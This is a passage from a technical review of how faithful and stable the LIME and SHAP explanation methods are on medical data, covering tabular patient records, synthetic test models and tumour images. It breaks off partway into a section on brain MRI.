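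A model can learn the associations in its data correctly and still mislead about causes, like the risk model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. In the survey model that Chen and colleagues trained, higher systolic blood pressure and a larger waist lowered the predicted risk of death. The coefficients reflect how these two measures relate to death among people of the same age and income in that survey, and illness can lower both measures.

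In the Wisconsin network, the attribution for worst radius is limited in a different way, because large nuclei are a sign of cancer that is already there. They can help a doctor diagnose the cancer without having caused it. To find out whether something raises a person's risk of breast cancer, researchers have to measure it before the disease develops and account for other differences between people who have the disease and those who don't. Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP and LIME to suggest hypotheses, and studies of this kind to test them.

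## Fidelity and stability scores on patient records

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) measured the fidelity and stability of LIME and SHAP on four public health data sets, including the breast cancer table that Sathyan and colleagues used. The study applied both methods to a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, rather than to a neural network, and that choice accounts for SHAP's most impressive score.

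### Five methods on four health tables

The largest data set, used to predict caesarean sections, has 26,284 records from national health surveys. The others contain 1,151 records on diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes), records of the 569 breast masses, and 520 records for detecting early diabetes.

Qureshi and colleagues trained five kinds of model on each data set but explained the same kind throughout, so that differences between LIME, SHAP and Anchors would come from the methods, not the models. They chose the random forest because it had the best average rank on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. It classified at least 97% of test cases correctly on three data sets. On retinopathy it classified 68% correctly and had the lowest F1 of the five models.

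Anchors explains the forest with an if-then rule, such as "age over 45 and BMI over 30", under which the forest nearly always gives the same prediction. The other two methods are models that produce their own explanations. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features. TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, selects features for each patient as it computes the score. It was the only neural network in the study, and the study did not use LIME or SHAP to explain it.

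| Metric | Calculation | Methods scored |
|---|---|---|
| Score fidelity | 1 minus the gap between the model's probability and the one the explanation implies | LIME, SHAP |
| Decision fidelity | share of patients for whom the model and the explanation imply the same class | LIME, SHAP |
| Simplicity | number of features above a set fraction of the largest attribution, or number of conditions in a rule | all five |
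| Consistency | agreement between two methods on the order of the top five features, from −1 to 1 | LIME, SHAP, TabNet |
| Robustness | change in the explanation after small random noise in the patient's data (lower is better) | all five |
| Precision | among cases that fit a rule, the share with the same prediction | Anchors |
| Coverage | share of all cases that fit the rule | Anchors |

The averages for LIME and SHAP were:

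| | Caesarean | Retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fidelity, LIME | 0.890 | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.791 |
| Score fidelity, SHAP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decision fidelity, LIME | 0.932 | 0.538 | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Decision fidelity, SHAP | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Features above 10% of the largest, LIME | 1.82 | 9.86 | 9.93 | 9.95 |
| Features above 10% of the largest, SHAP | 3.86 | 11.44 | 13.86 | 8.93 |
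| Change after noise, LIME | 0.0477 | 0.0428 | 0.0422 | 0.0672 |
| Change after noise, SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0132 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| Agreement between LIME and SHAP | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

LIME's worst result is its decision fidelity on the retinopathy data. LIME's linear model put almost half of the patients in the opposite class from the forest, so for those patients a doctor would have read reasons for a prediction the forest didn't make. LIME's average error in probability was no larger on the retinopathy data than on the diabetes data. The likely cause of the low fidelity is that a forest with 68% accuracy gives many patients a score near 0.5, where a modest error is enough to change the class.

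Agreement on ranking was only 0.16 on the breast cancer table, where Sathyan and colleagues had found that LIME and SHAP agreed on the direction of the main effects.

LIME's simplicity scores reflect its software's default setting, which is to list ten features. On three of the data sets, LIME nearly always listed all ten.

Anchors worked well where short rules were available. On the diabetes data, rules with about two conditions covered 36% of people, with a precision of 0.93. On the retinopathy data, at the strictest setting, the average rule had 17 conditions and covered 1% of cases.

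The robustness scores need the most careful interpretation. Most features in the diabetes data are yes-or-no symptoms coded as 0 or 1, and a decision tree normally places its cut-off halfway between. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 can't push a 0 past 0.5, so the forest's output and SHAP's attributions were unlikely to change much. LIME draws new perturbations each time it runs, and Qureshi and colleagues report no rerun without noise, so some or all of LIME's change may be ordinary variation between runs. They also caution that the noise does not represent realistic differences between patients.

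A good robustness score can mean little, since even an inaccurate network can get one. TabNet's explanations on the breast cancer data changed by 0.0000 on average, but the network classified only 43% of the cases correctly.

The paper's example of an unstable Anchors rule also looks like an error. It gives two rules for the same patient, one from before the noise was added and one from after. The first requires an age of at most 47.5 and the second an age above 58, but the noise is too small to change a patient's age by ten years.

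### Why SHAP scores 1.000 on a random forest

Qureshi and colleagues compute SHAP's score fidelity by adding all the attributions to the reference output and comparing the total with the forest's probability. TreeSHAP makes the two equal by construction. Each tree's attributions add up to the difference between the tree's output for the patient and its reference output. The forest's output and attributions are averages of those of its trees, so the same relationship holds for the forest.

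Suppose a forest has two trees. One returns 0.9 for the patient against a reference of 0.4, so its attributions sum to 0.5. The other returns 0.5 against 0.2, so its attributions sum to 0.3. The forest returns 0.7, its reference is 0.3 and its attributions sum to 0.4. The reconstruction is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the score fidelity is

$$1 - \Bigl|\,f(x) - \Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr)\Bigr| = 1 - |0.7 - 0.7| = 1$$

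The test checks only the total of SHAP's attributions, not how SHAP divided it among the features. In the earlier example of a patient with two findings, the attributions were 0.35 and 0.25 above a reference of 0.1. An explanation that attributed the whole 0.6 to the patient's ID number, which is not an input to the model, would also score 1.000.

LIME can score lower than SHAP even when it gives the same attributions. With a very wide kernel, LIME's coefficients for the two findings are also 0.35 and 0.25, but its intercept is 0.025 because the line is fitted to all four combinations of findings. Its total is 0.625, against a true score of 0.7, so its score fidelity is 0.925. The difference from SHAP's 1.000 comes entirely from the intercept, which doctors would not look at.

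Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the score of 1.000 is expected when TreeSHAP is used on a random forest, and is not evidence that SHAP is superior. The score is even less relevant to neural networks, because TreeSHAP doesn't run on them. Kernel SHAP does, but its regression has to match the prediction, so it would also score 1.000, even if it had sampled too few subsets to estimate each feature's share properly.

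### LEAF's common metrics

Five years earlier, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) proposed a common set of metrics for LIME and Kernel SHAP in *To trust or not to trust an explanation* and released them as software called LEAF. One metric, local concordance, resembles score fidelity but counts only the features shown to the reader, so SHAP is no longer guaranteed to score 1.

They illustrate this with a random forest that predicts frequent caffeine use from personality traits and similar features. For one person, the forest returned 0.72, but SHAP's four largest attributions brought the total to only 0.67. SHAP's local concordance was 0.949 and LIME's was 0.78. The loss from keeping only four attributions could be larger on the breast cancer table, where Qureshi and colleagues found that SHAP gave substantial credit to about 14 features.

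LEAF also measures local fidelity, which is how well a linear model built from the explanation classifies artificial points around the person. For the same person and the same forest, LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375, so LIME did better on this metric and SHAP on the other. Amparore and colleagues point out that local fidelity favours LIME, because LEAF generates the points the way LIME does and LIME fits its model to such points. SHAP's attributions also aren't meant to be estimates of slopes, so the test has to convert them by dividing each one by the distance between the person's value and the background value.

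Another LEAF metric, prescriptivity, tests whether an explanation correctly shows how to change a model's prediction. LEAF changes the patient's data until the explanation predicts a probability of 0.5, then runs the model on the changed data. In one example, a neural network with 100 hidden neurons gave a fictional 49-year-old smoker a heart risk score of 0.81. Changing three features, including a cut in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, lowered the score to about 0.49, close to the 0.5 that SHAP's explanation predicted. Amparore and colleagues chose this case because it worked well. On the caffeine data, explanations of neural networks scored poorly on prescriptivity, whichever method produced them.

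### Random sampling

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer data set. The model was a random forest of 500 trees, and each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied between runs.

The variation comes from how LIME selects features. It adds them one at a time, each time choosing the feature most strongly correlated with the linear model's remaining error. When two features are similarly correlated, a new set of perturbations can reverse their order, which affects every later step.

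S-LIME adds a statistical test to each step. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two strongest correlations, estimated from n perturbations. S-LIME accepts the leading feature only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Here σ̂² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single perturbation. The factor of 2 accounts for random error in both the current run and a rerun. Z_α sets how small the risk of a reversal must be, and is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. If the gap is too small, S-LIME works out how many perturbations it needs and starts again:

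$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where p is the estimated risk of a reversal with the current n. If 1,000 perturbations leave a risk of 20%, Z_p is 0.84 and S-LIME increases the number to about 3,800. Two features that matter equally would keep it running indefinitely, so the user can set an upper limit.

S-LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on neural networks. But it stabilises only the selection of features. If a linear model fits the network badly around a patient, S-LIME will return the same poor explanation each time.

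Kernel SHAP explanations can also change between runs, because the method usually samples subsets of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, which is below the software's default limit of 2,068, so Kernel SHAP evaluates them all and a rerun gives the same answer. With 15 features there are 32,768 subsets, and it has to sample. Amparore and colleagues explained 100 cases from each of four data sets 50 times and compared which features each run selected. SHAP was perfectly stable on the caffeine data, which have ten features. Its selections varied on the heart-risk, breast cancer and arrhythmia data, which have between 15 and 279 features. SHAP was slightly more stable than LIME on average, but both did badly in some cases, and Amparore and colleagues conclude that SHAP is not more stable in general.

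Of the six kinds of model in this experiment, a neural network with one hidden layer and a support vector machine were the hardest to explain consistently. On the heart-risk data, Amparore and colleagues also varied the size of the network. Explanations tended to become less stable as the networks became more complex, though the pattern was irregular. Accuracy rose from 68% to 87% as they added neurons to a single layer, so the networks a hospital would prefer often had less stable explanations. Whether the network had classified the patient correctly made little difference to stability.

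### The choice of background records

Sampling error shrinks as SHAP evaluates more feature subsets, but changing the background data changes the values SHAP estimates. In a linear model, every attribution shifts with the background average, and the average of 30 randomly chosen patients typically differs from the whole group's average by about 18% of a standard deviation.

Rare yes-or-no features cause larger jumps in attribution. If 3% of patients have a feature, about 40% of random backgrounds of 30 patients will include nobody with it. If the patient being explained also lacks the feature, replacing their value with one from such a background changes nothing, so the feature's attribution is exactly zero. It may be nonzero with a background that includes someone who has the feature.

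*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of the variation on data from 3,670 patients. The task was to predict arm lymphedema, a lasting swelling, after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The original predictor was an ensemble of 30 neural networks. LIME and SHAP explained a set of 207 if-then rules, with 79 inputs, that an algorithm had extracted from the ensemble, rather than the networks themselves.

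Each method ran five times per patient. Each LIME run used 1,000 new perturbations, and each Kernel SHAP run used 300 subsets and a new background of 30 patients.

| | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between two runs, all 79 inputs | 0.619 | 0.592 |
| Top-ten inputs that two runs share, approximately | 8 | 6 |
| Average fall in the score in a deletion test | 0.225 | 0.378 |
| Correlation with the effect of changing one input | 0.251 | 0.336 |

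A doctor who ran SHAP twice would therefore see about four of the ten leading inputs replaced. Umbrico and colleagues attribute this to the background data, but the sampled subsets also changed in every run. Each run used only 300 subsets, while the software's default for 79 inputs would be 2,206 by the rule that Amparore and colleagues give. Rerunning SHAP with the background fixed would have shown how much of the variation came from sampling the subsets. Using more subsets would reduce that part. Reducing the rest would require a larger background, or one that the hospital chooses deliberately and reports.

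LIME's better overlap is less of an advantage than it appears, because part of it comes from four inputs that were among LIME's top five for more than 99% of patients. Two of the four only recorded that information was missing. LIME's linear model also fitted the rules poorly. It accounted for 56% of the variation in their output near each patient, and its prediction for the patient was off by 0.187 on average.

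SHAP did better in the deletion test, which replaced the top ten inputs one after another with values from other patients. Replacing inputs in random order lowered the score by only 0.039, so both methods had found inputs that mattered to the rules. The test suits SHAP because SHAP also fills in absent inputs with other patients' values. Umbrico and colleagues averaged each method's five runs before the test, so the 0.378 comes from a steadier explanation than the single run a doctor would normally see.

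### Opposite winners on heart disease and breast cancer

Two studies published in 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether to prefer LIME or SHAP. *ProfileXAI*, by Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, describes a system that chooses an explanation method for each patient and has a language model put the result into words. In their tests, LIME offered the best balance of fidelity and stability. *Can We Trust Explanation!*, by Shah, ten Teije and Volders, used synthetic records modelled on the Dutch cancer registry to predict breast cancer treatments, and found SHAP better on both measures.

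| | Heart disease | Thyroid cancer | Breast cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Corrales and colleagues | Corrales and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
| Explained model | neural network | random forest | random forest |
| Cases tested | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Fidelity measure | infidelity (lower is better) | infidelity (lower is better) | match between the explanation's predictions and the forest's |
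| Fidelity result | LIME 0.30, SHAP 0.36 | LIME 0.08, SHAP 0.23 | SHAP higher overall |
| Stability measure | response to altered inputs (lower is better) | response to altered inputs (lower is better) | overlap of the top five features over five reruns |
| Stability result | LIME 0.16, SHAP 1.76 | LIME 1.65, SHAP 1.97 | SHAP more stable |

On the heart disease data, LIME and SHAP are nearly tied on fidelity. Their average scores over 100 patients differ by 0.06, which could easily be chance, because the scores varied from patient to patient with a standard deviation of about 0.4. LIME's advantage on the thyroid data is clearer.

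The fidelity measures also differ. The two-finding example showed that the choice of perturbations can decide which method scores better on infidelity. Shah and colleagues define two formulas for comparing the explanation's predictions with the forest's, but don't state which one produced their plots. If their comparison used SHAP's total for the patient, SHAP had the same built-in advantage as in the PLOS ONE study by Qureshi and colleagues.

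The stability results don't directly contradict each other, because LIME's explanations can vary between runs and still change little when the patient's data changes. One setting may explain much of LIME's low score on heart disease. By default, LIME's software sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins and explains the prediction in terms of the bins. Two patients whose blood pressures differ slightly but fall in the same bin then get almost the same explanation, even if the network scores them differently. Corrales and colleagues don't report whether they kept this default, or which SHAP estimator and background data they used.

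The type of model probably matters too. In Corrales and colleagues' tests, SHAP's stability score was 11 times LIME's on the neural network but only 1.2 times LIME's on the random forest. However, they changed the data set along with the model, so their results can't separate the two effects. Qureshi and colleagues used TreeSHAP to explain their forests, and its explanations changed far less than LIME's when they altered the input.

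Shah and colleagues also found that the features SHAP identified as important matched Dutch treatment guidelines more closely than LIME's did. This result concerns plausibility. In the study by Corrales and colleagues, SHAP received slightly higher satisfaction ratings than LIME, but the ratings came from a language model playing the part of the users.

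## Tests on models whose reasoning is known

The studies of patient records scored LIME and SHAP without correct attributions for comparison. Researchers can obtain these by choosing a model simple enough that they can work out exactly what each feature contributes to a prediction. They then run LIME and SHAP as if the model were opaque and compare the results. This way, they don't need a substitute such as the expert markings often used for scans. Ribeiro and colleagues used this design in 2016 to count how many of the words behind a simple classifier's predictions LIME recovered. Later tests also checked the sizes of the attributions and included neural networks.

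### True contributions and MatchEffects

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and three other methods on models that add up separate parts:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} C_j$$

Here D_j is the set of features that part j uses, and C_j is the amount that part j adds to the output for this input. A part that uses one feature is a main effect, and a part that uses several is an interaction effect. Each part can be highly complicated, even a neural network. Because the last step only adds the parts together, the researchers know each part's contribution exactly.

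LIME and SHAP give one number per feature, but an interaction effect has a single number for several features. To make the two comparable, the MatchEffects algorithm links each effect in the model to each explained feature that the effect uses, then groups everything joined by a chain of links. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the total of the true contributions in each group with the total from the explanation.

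The researchers first have to convert the attributions to the same scale. For LIME, they multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. SHAP's attributions measure a difference from an average, so the researchers add back the average of the true contributions.

Suppose a model's score is 2x₁ + x₂x₃. The features vary independently, x₁ averages 1, and the other two average 0. The patient has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3, so the true contributions are 4 from 2x₁ and 3 from x₂x₃.

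| Group | True contribution | SHAP's attributions | SHAP after adding the average | LIME's coefficients times values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6 |

The LIME column assumes a narrow kernel, which makes each coefficient equal to the model's slope at the patient's values. LIME's totals are 4 and 6 and the true totals are 4 and 3, so the distance between them is 3. Carmichael and Scheirer also measure cosine distance, which compares only the direction of the two sets of numbers. It is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Here it is about 0.06.

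Marginal SHAP always has zero error on this test when it is calculated exactly. SHAP divides each part's contribution only among the features that the part uses. The shares add up to the contribution minus its average, so adding the average back restores the contribution. Any error in SHAP's result therefore comes from estimating the Shapley values or from the averages used in the conversion.

LIME can be marked wrong on this test even when its coefficients are right. In the example, raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, as its coefficient implies, but the total is too high because the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ both include the interaction. Curved effects cause a similar problem. At x = 2, an effect of x² contributes 4 to the score. Its slope there is also 4, and multiplying that slope by the value of x gives 8. LIME's error on this test therefore includes both real mistakes and the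 difference between the slopes LIME estimates and the contributions they are compared with.

The test also ignores how an explanation divides credit within a group. Attributions of 10 for x₂ and −7 for x₃ would get a perfect score. In an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) address this by reporting how finely the groups separate the features. For each link, they divide the number of features the two sides share by the number that appear on either side. They average the results within each group and then across groups. The example scores 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, or 0.75 overall. If one effect used all 30 features of the breast cancer table, the score would be 1/30.

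### How errors grow with features and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 formulas at random, with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. Some features had no effect on the output. SHAP had the smallest errors, but the errors of all the explanation methods grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction.

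LIME explained 39% of the formulas, while SHAP explained 91%. Many formulas contained operations such as logarithms and square roots, which have no real-number result for some inputs, and LIME's perturbations often included such inputs. The averages for LIME and SHAP therefore cover different sets of formulas. LIME's errors even seemed to fall as the number of features rose, because the larger formulas it could explain were the simpler ones.

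SHAP likely did worse on larger formulas because Kernel SHAP can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the subsets of 1,024 features. Carmichael and Scheirer also reduced the background data to 100 representative records, which may have added some error. They blame the errors partly on the assumption that features are independent, but that can't explain the worse results on larger formulas, because they drew every feature independently.

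They then trained models on four real data sets, none of them medical, covering Boston house prices, reoffending, home credit, and small images of handwritten digits. The generalized additive models (GAMs) add up smooth curves, while the neural networks add up the outputs of small separate networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explanations and the true contributions.

| Data | Model | LIME | SHAP |
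|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | GAM | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| House prices | neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Reoffending | GAM | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Reoffending | neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home credit | GAM | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home credit | neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Digits | neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

SHAP's errors on the tables are tiny, as expected from its definition when the estimates are good. The digit network was harder to explain because it had 120 pixels and combined them in pairs. SHAP's worst explanation of a digit gave some contributions the wrong sign.

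The house price and reoffending models had very few interactions. Their groups separated the features almost completely, with scores of 0.98 and 0.97, so double-counted interactions can explain little of LIME's error on them. Curved effects may explain more. Default settings are a less likely cause than in some of the patient-record studies, because Carmichael and Scheirer switched off LIME's sorting of values into bins and let it use every feature, although they did not tune the kernel width.

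One feature in the house price data encodes the proportion of Black residents in a town. LIME recovered roughly the average contribution of this feature to the network's predicted price, but not how the contribution changed from town to town, so an auditor using LIME could miss those changes. SHAP followed them closely.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explanations that reproduced the model's output more closely (higher surrogate fidelity) had more accurate contributions. The rank correlation between fidelity and accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models. Each correlation is based on only four or five explanation methods, so one change in their order can alter it substantially. Still, the low values suggest that measuring fidelity is not a reliable substitute for checking the contributions themselves.

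### Which features a decision tree used

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a decision tree on each of six data sets, including medical data. They counted a feature as relevant to a prediction if the tree checked it on the way to that prediction. They then measured recall, the share of these relevant features that the explanation ranked highly, and precision, the share of the explanation's top features that the tree had checked. They averaged ten explanations per case, which made the results steadier than a single run of LIME would be.

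| Data | Features | Recall, LIME | Recall, SHAP | Precision, LIME | Precision, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (medical) | 8 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| Breast cancer (medical) | 30 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income | 104 | 0.756 | 0.992 | 0.958 | 0.850 |
| House prices | 13 | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.932 |
| Bicycle hire | 12 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Student results | 58 | 0.802 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.995 |

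LIME and SHAP performed similarly on the two medical data sets. LIME missed more of the relevant features on the income and student data, which have the most features, and Velmurugan and colleagues link this to LIME's instability. SHAP's results come from TreeSHAP, so they don't carry over to neural networks.

The high recall on diabetes is much weaker evidence than the recall of 0.85 on breast cancer, because choosing features at random would score higher on diabetes. To measure recall, the researchers proposed taking as many top features as there are steps in the tree's longest path. The diabetes tree's longest path had five steps, and a random choice of five of the eight features would recover 62.5% of the relevant ones on average. On breast cancer, a random choice of five from 30 would recover only 17%.

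The features on a tree's decision path are also a questionable standard for judging explanations. Suppose a tree first checks whether a patient's nuclei are large, and returns 1 if they are. Otherwise it checks their texture, and returns 1 if the texture is coarse and 0 if not. For a patient with both findings, the path contains only size. If half of all patients have each finding, independently of the other, the tree's average output is 0.75. SHAP then gives each of this patient's findings 0.125, and the path measure counts the credit for texture as a mistake.

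But a second tree could check texture first and give every patient the same score as the first tree. Its path for this patient would contain only texture. A method that uses only the model's outputs, like LIME, cannot distinguish the two trees, so its explanation cannot match both paths. Some of the errors in the table may therefore reflect the way the tree was written.

Velmurugan and colleagues also used the trees to choose settings for a test on boosted trees, which are harder to read. They moved the important features just outside the range that the explanation implied was relevant, and measured how far the output changed. The average change was 50% for LIME's ranges and 12% for SHAP's on the diabetes data, and 11% and less than 1% on the breast cancer data. On the three data sets with numerical outcomes, the output never changed for either method. The researchers think the moves were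 too small to take a case to a different end point of the trees. If so, the zeros are a fault of the test, and show how hard it is to carry a testing method from a transparent model to an opaque one.

### Exact slopes in an ordinary network

In *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang got an exact answer from a neural network without making it additive. Their networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. As long as the same units stay on, such a network is exactly linear.

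A small network with the output 3·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2·max(0, x₂) has different linear formulas for different patients. For a patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both units are on and the output is 3x₁ − x₂. For a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the first unit is off and the output is 2x₂. Software can find the linear formula for each region of a larger network's input space in the same way.

Sun and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 20 units on a credit data set and explained 50 test cases. They varied a penalty on the weights to produce networks with 11 to 634 linear regions. The explanations agreed less with the exact answer as the number of regions rose. At 634 regions, both LIME and SHAP put fewer than one of the top five features in the correct position on average. The share of top-five features that had the same position and sign in both methods also fell, from 0.82 to 0.24.

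Beyond about 150 regions, the networks fitted the training data increasingly well but did worse on new cases, so a careful developer would not choose the most complex ones. The exact formula for a case also applies only within that case's region, which may be very small in a complex network. LIME's perturbations can cross many regions, and SHAP compares the case with background data that may lie far outside its region. Their explanations could therefore differ from the exact formula and still describe the network's wider behaviour correctly. But a doctor who read them as the effect of a small change in one patient's data would be misled.

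The researchers also trained several kinds of transparent model on ten data sets, including the breast cancer table. They compared feature rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, with more weight on the top features. For the breast cancer network, LIME scored 0.79 and SHAP 0.64. For an explainable boosting machine trained on the same table, LIME scored 0.50 and SHAP 0.62. Which method scored higher depended on the model, even on the same data.

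### The objection that these models are too simple

A model simple enough for its reasoning to be known may not resemble one that a hospital would use. Velmurugan and colleagues tested a decision tree for breast cancer with six splits, and Sun and colleagues tested networks with 40 hidden units. Carmichael and Scheirer's additive networks could combine features only in ways the researchers had chosen, while a clinical network may combine all its inputs.

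This objection is strong when a method tests well. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that their test can identify poor methods but cannot prove that a method is faithful for all models. Velmurugan and colleagues make the same point about decision trees. A claim about every model in a class requires a mathematical proof, like the impossibility result by Bilodeau and colleagues. SHAP's near-zero errors are especially hard to generalize, because in a network where all 30 features interact, MatchEffects would put them in one group and compare only their total. That is almost the same check that gave SHAP a score of 1.000 on the patient records.

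Carmichael and Scheirer argue that typical neural networks have more interactions than the models in their tests, and more features in each interaction. A method that fails on these easier models should therefore not be expected to do well on typical networks.

A method's failure on a simple model suggests it will fail on a neural network only if the simple model is easier for it to explain, which isn't always true. LIME's error on the reoffending data was 0.781 for the GAM but 0.062 for the neural network. LIME's failure to explain most of the random formulas doesn't carry over to clinical networks either, because they return a score for any list of numbers, including values no patient could have.

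The reply is more convincing about the number of features and interactions, because errors rose with both in the random formulas and clinical networks often have many of each. The lymphedema study by Umbrico and colleagues is consistent with this. Its model had 79 inputs, and both methods' attributions were only weakly related to the effect of changing one of them.

A hospital could bring the test closer to practice by training an additive network on its own records and checking whether its chosen explanation method and settings recover the known contributions. If they don't, the hospital has a reason to change the settings or the method before showing explanations to doctors. If the additive network predicts as well as the opaque one, the hospital could use it instead and read the contributions directly. Carmichael and Scheirer favour such models for high-stakes decisions.

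## Medical images compared with expert markings

Researchers often judge LIME and SHAP on scans by how well the areas they highlight match a doctor's outline of the tumour, even though the network may have used something outside the outline.

### How LIME and SHAP divide an image

Even a small mammogram, 227 by 227, has 51,529 pixels, too many to mask one by one. LIME and most versions of SHAP therefore mask whole regions and give each region a single attribution score. LIME usually draws the regions with a segmentation algorithm that follows edges in colour or brightness, while SHAP often uses rectangular blocks. Deep SHAP doesn't mask regions, so it can score individual pixels.

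The size of LIME's regions limits how precise its maps can be. In *MRxaI*, a study of brain scans by Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), LIME divided each image of 256 by 256 pixels into about 40 regions, averaging about 1,640 pixels each. If a 400-pixel tumour lies inside a region of that size, LIME can only highlight it together with about three times as much healthy tissue.

Smaller regions give a sharper map, but when LIME masks a small part of a large tumour, the rest is still visible and the score may hardly change. Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, reports that LIME gave low weights everywhere when tumour filled the whole image, because no single region made a difference to the score. To deal with this, Costa da Silva's "squaregrid" version of LIME combines several region sizes. It explains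 each image with seven square grids of 9 to 576 cells and adds up the seven maps.

The result also depends on what the method puts in a masked region. Suppose that a network's score equals the brightness of one region, which contains a uniform tumour of brightness 0.8, and that healthy tissue has a brightness of 0.3.

| Masking value | Brightness after masking | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.8 |
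| Typical healthy tissue | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The region's own mean | 0.8 | 0 |

By default, LIME masks each image region with that region's own mean value. The network in this example relies only on the tumour, but replacing the uniform tumour with its mean changes nothing, so LIME would assign it no importance. Real tumours are less uniform, but Blake and colleagues found that mean values produced perturbations with too little variety, probably because brain scans are so homogeneous.

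SHAP can blur a region instead. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so a narrow blur leaves the middle of a large tumour as bright as before, while a wide one mixes in surrounding tissue. Blake and colleagues tried several widths and found no single best one. The maps changed with the width, and some were empty.

### A mammogram network and two radiologists

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification* (Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, 2022) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method, RISE, on a network that classifies breast masses as benign or malignant. RISE covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible, so it doesn't need to divide the image into regions.

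The researchers used 2,236 mammograms from two public collections and an eight-layer network originally designed to detect brain tumours. The network classified 54 of the 56 test images correctly. Because tumours on mammograms can be tiny, the researchers set LIME to produce many small regions, then highlighted the six with the highest attributions. For SHAP, they used Kernel SHAP with its default regions. They then took the same number of top-ranked pixels from each method and counted how many appeared in both sets.

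On average, LIME and RISE shared 28% of these pixels, LIME and SHAP 25%, and RISE and SHAP 22%. All three shared only 9%. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of the pixels were weakly correlated (0.15), and neither had any real correlation with RISE's.

These figures are hard to interpret because Rafferty and colleagues don't report how much of each image LIME's six regions covered. Two random maps that each cover a quarter of an image share 25% of their pixels on average. Agreement also rose when the researchers let LIME highlight more regions, as it would for random maps. The overlap may therefore be little better than chance.

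Two radiologists then scored the maps for ten of the images, five benign and five malignant. A score of 0 meant that the map completely differed from the radiologist's opinion, and 3 meant complete agreement. The totals, out of a possible 30, were:

| | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Second radiologist | 4 | 7 | 4 |

No map received a 3. The radiologists said that none of the methods identified a whole tumour, and that the maps showed fragments scattered across the image that did not match the shape, margins or density of the mass. LIME did especially badly on the malignant images, where nine of its ten scores were 0.

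Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, probably because it doesn't use regions. But its lead comes entirely from the first radiologist's scores, and the second gave SHAP the highest total. The two radiologists gave the same score to only 17 of the 30 maps. Ten images are too few to rank the methods reliably, but the scores were consistently low enough to show that the maps didn't look right to either radiologist.

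The researchers blame the explanation methods rather than the network, because the network was accurate. But their observations leave room for doubt, because all three methods tended to highlight the background on the same images, usually those with irregular breast shapes. Masking the background may have made the images unlike those the network was trained on, or the network may have used the outline of the breast or something else in the background. High accuracy doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the test images came from the same two collections as the training images. Replacing the background with that of another mammogram and checking whether the score changed would have helped to distinguish between these possibilities.

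### Overlap with brain tumours on MRI

Blake and colleagues assessed the explanations with a calculation instead of a radiologist's opinion. They used scans of 110 patients with low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour, in which a radiologist had already outlined the tumours. The data set has 3,929 slices, of which 1,370 show a tumour. They left out 118 slices in which the network, a ResNet-50, had missed the tumour.

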